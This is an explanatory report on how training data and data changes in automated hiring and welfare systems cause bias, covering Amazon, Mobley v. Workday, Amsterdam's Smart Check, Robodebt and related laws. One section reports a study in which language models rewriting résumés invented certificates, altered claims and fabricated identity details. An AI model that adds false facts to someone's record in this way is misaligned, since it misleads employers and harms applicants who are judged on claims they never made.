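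Deleting applicants' sex from the training data may not remove past discrimination. Suppose an employer hired 300 of 1,000 men and only 30 of 200 equally qualified women. Forty of the women mentioned a women's club or college on their résumés, and the employer hired six of those 40. After it deletes the column for sex, the hiring rate in the data is still 15 per cent for people who mentioned such a club or college, and 28 per cent for everyone else. The labels haven't changed, so a model can learn to mark down anything that women mention more often than men.

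Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's" and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't use others to penalise women, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The California Civil Rights Department (2024) gives a similar example of a tool that rejects women because it imitates a company's male-dominated workforce.

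### Invented qualifications

Language models can also add invented details to a résumé. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, measured how often this happens when a model tailors a résumé to a job description, a service that both applicants and recruiters use. Later stages of the pipeline write interview questions and give feedback on the answers, so an interview question can be about a certificate the model invented.

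The July 2026 paper used ten synthetic résumés, each paired with two job descriptions. Every job description contained a trap, a plausible requirement that the candidate did not meet. The pipeline ran three times for each pair under each of three conditions, 180 runs in total. In the first condition, nobody intervened. In the second, the prompt contained a guardrail, strict instructions not to add facts or exaggerate existing ones. In the third, the prompt had no guardrail, but a person compared the rewritten résumé with a list of the candidate's true claims and corrected it.

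A language model from another company then counted the fabrications, which included altered claims and dropped qualifiers such as "basic". The table shows the third condition before and after the human review, next to the guardrail. (The fully automatic runs gave almost the same results as the unreviewed ones.)

| | Before human review | After human review | Guardrail, no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
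| Résumés with at least one fabrication | 96.7% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Fabrications per résumé | 6.88 | 2.82 | 0.92 |
| Invented names or other identity details | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Traps in which the résumé claimed the missing qualification | 47.4% | 1.8% | 5.3% |

The reviewer removed every invented identity but missed 111 of the 244 new claims and 10 of the 22 dropped qualifiers. In one review, the reviewer added a fabrication to a clean résumé. The reviewer removed nearly all the false claims prompted by the traps, perhaps because the written procedure ended with a check of every requirement in the job description. A recruiter could easily copy that step.

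Takano sensibly recommends using both the guardrail and the reviewer, but did not test them together. The only reviewer was Takano, so the results can't show how well recruiters would do. Most recruiters would have the original résumé, but not a numbered list of its claims. The counts are also approximate. When Takano checked 20 of the automatic judge's verdicts, 18 were right, and the hard cases were mild embellishments, which belong to the most common types of fabrication.

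The main runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a smaller test without a guardrail, the newer Claude Fable 5 fabricated something in 18 of 20 résumés, but it invented no identities and fell for only about a tenth of the traps.

### If rewritten résumés become training data

Takano tested documents passing through a pipeline but did not train a model on them. An employer that stores the rewritten résumés with its hiring decisions could easily train a model on them later.

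Suppose 200 of 1,000 past applicants had a certificate, and half of them passed a skills test. Of the 800 without the certificate, 10 per cent passed. A rewriting tool then adds the certificate to the résumés of 100 people who never earned it, ten of whom had passed. The stored data now contain 300 certificate holders, of whom 110 passed (37 per cent). The certificate's apparent advantage has dropped from 40 percentage points to 27, so the next model will give less weight to the certificate, even when an applicant really has one.

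The damage is different if the label is "invited to interview" and recruiters read only the rewritten résumés. The false certificates may then lead to interviews just as real ones do. The data will look consistent, and a model trained on them will score candidates higher for whatever the tool tends to add. Takano's traps suggest that these additions would tend to be skills employers ask for, so they wouldn't cancel out as random typing errors would.

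Applicants whose résumés combine very different specialties may be more exposed than others. Four of the synthetic résumés combined two specialties, and the number of altered roles and responsibilities rose with the difference between them, from 12 for a designer who also did web development to 36 for a lawyer who had moved into translation and localisation, each over 12 rewrites. This is weak evidence, with only one résumé at each level of difference, but it suggests that the bookkeeper who retrained as an analyst would be at risk. Human review would not solve the problem, because the plausible additions that got past the reviewer are also the hardest to find in a dataset years later. The employer would do better to train on the original résumés and keep the rewritten ones separate.

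### Outcome audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, as well as for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

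Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men (20 per cent) and 90 of 500 women (18 per cent). The impact ratio for women is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9. The same tool might select only 12 of the 300 applicants over 50 (4 per cent) and 278 of the 1,200 younger ones (23 per cent). The audit wouldn't reveal this gap, because the law doesn't require impact ratios for age.

An outcome audit can detect harm from a data change that no one knew about, but it can't identify the cause, and a vendor that retrains its tool every month could make many changes between annual audits. The law also sets no minimum ratio, and its scope is narrow. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, explains that a tool counts as substantially assisting a decision only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that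 treats the score as one of several equal factors may therefore need no audit.

Illinois also focuses on effects. An amendment to its Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must give notice that they use AI. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, so applicants there should check the current text before relying on it.

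### Records of data in California

California's rules come closer to covering training data. The state's employment regulations on automated-decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025 and apply to employers with five or more employees, according to Inside Privacy. The California Civil Rights Department (2025) announced that employers must keep automated-decision data for at least four years. Employers previously had to keep employment records for two years.

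The definition of that data determines how much of a pipeline the rule covers. The definition includes information about individual applicants and data that reflect employment decisions or outcomes. DCI Consulting (2026) summarises it as also including data used to "develop or customize" a system for a particular employer. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the 2024 draft also expressly covered "data used to train a machine learning algorithm", but the final version dropped those words.

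If an agent relabels some of one employer's past hires and a vendor then adapts its model to them, the altered labels are therefore covered. If the vendor relabels data for a general model that it sells to thousands of employers, the training set probably isn't covered. The regulations also don't expressly require a log of changes, but employers must keep the applications themselves. The bookkeeper's original résumé should therefore still exist, and comparing it with the parsed record that omits the certificate would reveal the error.

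Employers also have some reason to test their tools, because anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, can be relevant evidence in a discrimination case under a provision quoted by Data Protection Report (2025). The quality of the tests, how recent they are and how the employer responded to the results are also relevant. An employer that tested its model once and then accepted a year of automatic relabelling would have weak evidence.

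### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using Workday's software rejected him more than 100 times. He says one rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, partly because of biased training data.

Federal law prohibits discrimination by employers and their agents. Workday argued that it only supplied software. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. In July, the court let the main federal claims proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such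 as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person performs the function. A company that supplies a spreadsheet would not be an agent merely because an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants.

The judge gave the example of a vendor that secretly designed a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about the design, and without agency liability the vendor would not be liable either. Employers would be equally unaware if a vendor altered its training data for the same purpose.

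At that stage, the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She did not find that the software or its training data were biased. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it finds candidates for employers. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, for which Mobley must eventually prove that the tools caused a disparity.

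In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In June 2026 it ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that the company's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for those claims.

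On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

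The argument about different data matters for any claim over a data change. If Workday relabelled the training data for a shared model, the change could affect applicants to many employers in the same way, which would help those applicants sue as a group. But California's record-keeping rule probably doesn't cover the training data for a shared model. It clearly covers changes made for one employer, which are harder to challenge in a nationwide class action.

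Proving causation is difficult even with access to the company's records. According to Workday, the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and could not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday adds that applicants were rejected or heard nothing both from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence in Workday's favour, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply. Comparing rejection rates for older and younger applicants, with and without the features, would be much more informative.

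Federal agencies may be less willing to bring such cases. According to a June federal memo reported in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), enforcing disparate impact rules contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so private plaintiffs like Mobley can still sue over it despite the memo.

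### The suit against Eightfold

In their complaint against Eightfold, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik argue that the company is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, and that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The law covers reports on people's "character" and "personal characteristics" for employment purposes as well as credit. Their complaint doesn't depend on showing discrimination.

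If Kistler and Bhaumik are right, employers must tell applicants in a separate document that they will obtain a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of a report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains. The applicant could also dispute errors. Kistler and Bhaumik say they received none of this. They also allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and online activity, and draws conclusions about applicants' personalities.

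Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026). According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), the central legal question is whether a score that ranks job candidates can count as a consumer report. The case had moved from state to federal court by April (Akin Gump, 2026), and there is no public sign of a ruling on that question.

The complaint relies partly on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Under that guidance, a company that collects people's data to train a scoring algorithm for employers could be a consumer reporting agency. This could have extended the Act to the collection of training data, but the bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, so the court will have to interpret the Act without it.

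### What a rejected applicant could find out

Suppose the bookkeeper suspects that software caused the rejection. There are two possible problems: the missing certificate in their own record, and labels from past decisions that favoured younger people. The rules give them different kinds of help:

| Rule | The missing certificate | The old labels |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Can ask what types of data the tool uses and where they come from, but has no right to the record | Published ratios for sex and race, none for age |
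| California's employment regulations | Employer must keep the application and the tool's data, which a lawsuit or state investigation could obtain | Employer must keep them if they helped to customise its tool |
| Federal discrimination law | Can request the record once a lawsuit reaches the evidence stage | Can request them too, but must show that the tool caused a disparity |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it covers the tool | Gets a copy of the report before rejection and can dispute errors | Other people's labels would not normally be in the report |

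California's consumer privacy law also lets applicants to larger companies see and correct their data. This may be the easiest way to learn, without suing, that the certificate is missing.

Once the bookkeeper has the record, the employer can add the certificate and run the same model again to see whether the score changes. Testing the old labels is much harder. The two sides would first have to agree on which past applicants the employer should have hired, and the vendor would then have to retrain the model with different labels and compare the scores.

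## Public services and government decisions

Someone turned down by a private employer usually has to sue to find out how the employer's software works. But when Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked Amsterdam in 2023 for the code and documents behind Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model, the city sent them at once. City staff had reweighted the training data to make the model fairer. They then tried the model on real applicants, and the city abandoned it.

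### Reweighting a welfare model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to make this decision instead of the caseworker, so that it could investigate fewer people and find more real problems. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, sex or age.

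The city admitted that staff applied the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. More than half of the training examples had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
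| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

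It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The caseworkers' mistakes were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the bias, city staff changed the weights in the same direction as Kamiran and Calders' formula. Among people worth investigating, they gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse among people not worth investigating. People chose this correction and chose to correct only for nationality. After retraining, the share of applicants wrongly flagged was almost the same in both nationality groups.

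Two other gaps grew. The share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Innocent full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than other innocent applicants, and that gap widened too. The city had not tested for differences by parenthood. Lighthouse Reports found these effects by sending its tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned only totals to protect applicants' privacy. This required some trust, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

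### The live pilot

*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, a Dutch law article (Çapkurt, 2025), reports that the reweighted model scored 1,582 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023 and flagged 408 of them, or 26 per cent. Staff checked each flagged application against a list of six questions before passing it on. Applicants could opt out of the scoring, but nobody did.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also flagged too many people overall, probably because the city had set the cut-off too low. The over-flagging would have been easy to fix, but nobody has fully explained the reversed bias.

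Accounts differ on whether the model selected cases better than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no parallel results from caseworkers to compare with the model's.

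The city called its bias analysis inconclusive, and the small sample is part of the reason. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22 per cent difference would mean that about 112 women (14.2 per cent) and 92 men (11.6 per cent) were wrongly flagged. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.8 to +5.8 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero, or more than twice the estimate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the city would have needed about 5,500 applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted roughly another 12 months, which would have brought the total to about that number. But some of the extra applicants would have faced needless investigations.

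### Who objected and who stopped it

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop, arguing that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some of the variables the council had criticised, such as age, and continued the project.

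Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, objected to the reweighting itself. He argued that balancing errors by nationality doesn't guarantee fairness to women with a migration background, or to those women in particular postal codes, and that such biases are hard to detect. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project. Elected city councillors had learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

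Later that November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the commission that had approved the project, objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty and that the question is how much is acceptable. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, criticizes the city for returning to a selection process that its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

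### What an autonomous pipeline would have needed

An autonomous pipeline that had chosen the same weights would have had good reason to continue after the first round of tests, because the targeted gap had almost closed. To detect the new problem, it would have needed investigation results for new applicants, along with their sex, nationality and family situation, which the model did not use. It would also have needed investigations of a random sample of unflagged applicants to show which cases the model missed.

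Even with those results, the decision would have depended on how the software had been told to treat uncertainty. The gap between men and women in the example above would not have stopped the pilot under a rule to stop only if a gap was statistically significant, but it would have under a rule to continue only if the gap was clearly below 3 points, because the interval reaches 5.8. The alderman in effect required evidence that the model was acceptable, as the second rule does. An autonomous pipeline could follow such a rule, but a person has to choose it, preferably before seeing the results.

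The pipeline would also need a way to stop when its corrections aren't working. A program like FairAgent responds to a gap by adjusting its correction, so it might have reweighted the data again to help women and made matters worse for parents. The Participation Council's main objection was that the city should not score every applicant to find so little fraud, even if the errors were evenly spread. The software can't infer from investigation results whether the scoring is justified, so the city has to decide that before any data preparation starts.

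### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme changed the inputs to decisions about individuals, not training data, so it offers a narrower lesson about automatic estimates and who is responsible for them.

From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to compare the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with tax records, which gave only a yearly total. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as undeclared.

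Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The software would assign A$1,000 of income to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the person couldn't prove this was wrong, the department would demand money back. This is imputation by averaging, except that the department made the recipient find the true figures. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023).

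Individual appeals did not stop the Robodebt scheme or change its underlying calculation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was still running.

In 2023 a royal commission, an independent inquiry with powers to compel evidence, examined how the scheme had been approved. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had failed in his responsibility to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed, a finding he rejected. It also criticised senior officials and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption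 Commission.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two of the six, both officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while that department was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

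The Ombudsman's investigation mistakenly concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and the scheme then ran for more than two years. An auditor of a data pipeline could also reach the wrong conclusion if staff withheld the original labels or an engineer's warning.

### Estimated people in the US census

A court has accepted estimated records in official data under certain conditions. In the 2000 census, the US Census Bureau could not find out how many people lived at some addresses, or whether anyone did. It filled these gaps by copying the details of a similar nearby household. This added about 1.2 million people, or 0.4 per cent of the population. The increase was proportionally larger in North Carolina than in Utah, which moved a seat in Congress from Utah to North Carolina.

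Utah sued, arguing that the method was a form of sampling, which federal law prohibits for dividing up House seats, and that the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration". In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It stressed that the bureau had first made every effort to reach each household, that the estimates covered a tiny share of the population, and that leaving the gaps empty would have made the count less accurate. It therefore considered manipulation very unlikely.

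The case was about counting a population, so it does not generally permit using estimates against individuals or training a model on them. But any agency that fills in missing data could usefully check whether it meets the case's conditions. Robodebt would have done badly on them, because the department had not made every effort to obtain people's real fortnightly incomes, and using averages often made its information less accurate.

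### Three sets of rules

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to adopt its minimum practices for such systems. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support federal administrative decisions. Canada amended it in June 2025, and existing systems had to meet the new requirements by June 2026. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rules on automated decisions by companies and public bodies, and the new rules took effect in February 2026.

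| | US memorandum | Canadian directive | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data testing | Test the system before use; assess whether the data suit the purpose | Test the data for bias before launch; keep them traceable | No specific duty |
| Independent review | By someone not directly involved in development, who may work for the agency | By qualified experts, except for the lowest-impact systems | None |
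| Publication | List of AI uses and summaries of waivers | Impact assessment, and the expert review or a summary | None, though a separate policy requires central government departments to publish records |
| Named official | Chief AI officer; someone must also sign to accept the risk | Assistant deputy minister for the programme, or another named person | None |
| Appeal | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Agency must tell people how they can challenge the decision | Right to human intervention and to contest the decision |

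The Canadian directive comes closest to covering data changes, but it requires an agency to update its impact assessment only when the system's functionality or scope changes, and monthly relabelling may change neither. The US memorandum requires a summary of the training data, which could include a reweighting, but agencies can exempt small, time-limited pilots from the minimum practices. A US pilot like Smart Check might have qualified for this exemption. The memorandum also gives benefit claimants no right to sue if an agency ignores it.

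The UK safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. Staff reviewed every application that Smart Check flagged, so the safeguards probably wouldn't have applied. Çapkurt reaches a similar conclusion about Smart Check under Article 22 of the GDPR. The UK safeguards, like Article 22, probably don't cover changes to the training data anyway.

### What the public can find out and challenge

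Public bodies usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and Dutch courts extend this duty to the choice of whom to investigate. In a 2020 case that Çapkurt describes, the city of Eindhoven could not explain why it had selected someone's address, so the court could not check whether the profiling was lawful. Smart Check's design made such explanations easier, because staff could see the three facts that contributed most to a score. But like a lender's reasons for a refusal, those facts would not reveal a change to other people's records, in this case the reweighting.

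Published records can leave out the same information. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check's data sources, impact assessments and human checks, but not the reweighting. It marks the model as out of use but still includes a claim from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

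Auditors can check whether an agency follows its own rules. An audit described in Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) found that the city had a policy for responsible algorithms but mostly didn't monitor or follow up on the risks, and told its council about algorithms only in outline. Auditors can also check for biased treatment, but they may lack data on the groups they want to compare. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need such data and tests it on a rule-based system that checked student grants and had contributed to indirect discrimination.

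Legislative inquiries can examine ministers as well as software, and the political consequences can be severe, but even inquiries with strong powers can't reconstruct data provenance that nobody recorded. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 because the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the benefits office's risk model had breached people's right to privacy without justification. Çapkurt reports that the tax authority had also used the model's scores to train other models until 2019. Investigators could no longer establish how widely officials had shared the scores, or whether they had made decisions about individuals based on the scores alone.

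Courts can address training data more directly than most of these rules do. In the UK, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that a police force had breached its equality duty when it used facial recognition. The manufacturer kept its training data secret, and the force had never checked, either itself or through an independent party, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the force should have tried to find this out, though it did not find that the software was biased.

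In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court reviewed the formula Idaho used to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because they contained data-entry errors or made no sense, then fitted the formula to the rest. The court found the resulting budgets too arbitrary to satisfy the constitutional right to due process and ordered the state to fix the formula. The claimants didn't have to prove how each deleted record had affected their own budgets, but a rejected borrower or job applicant suing a private company might well have to provide that kind of proof.
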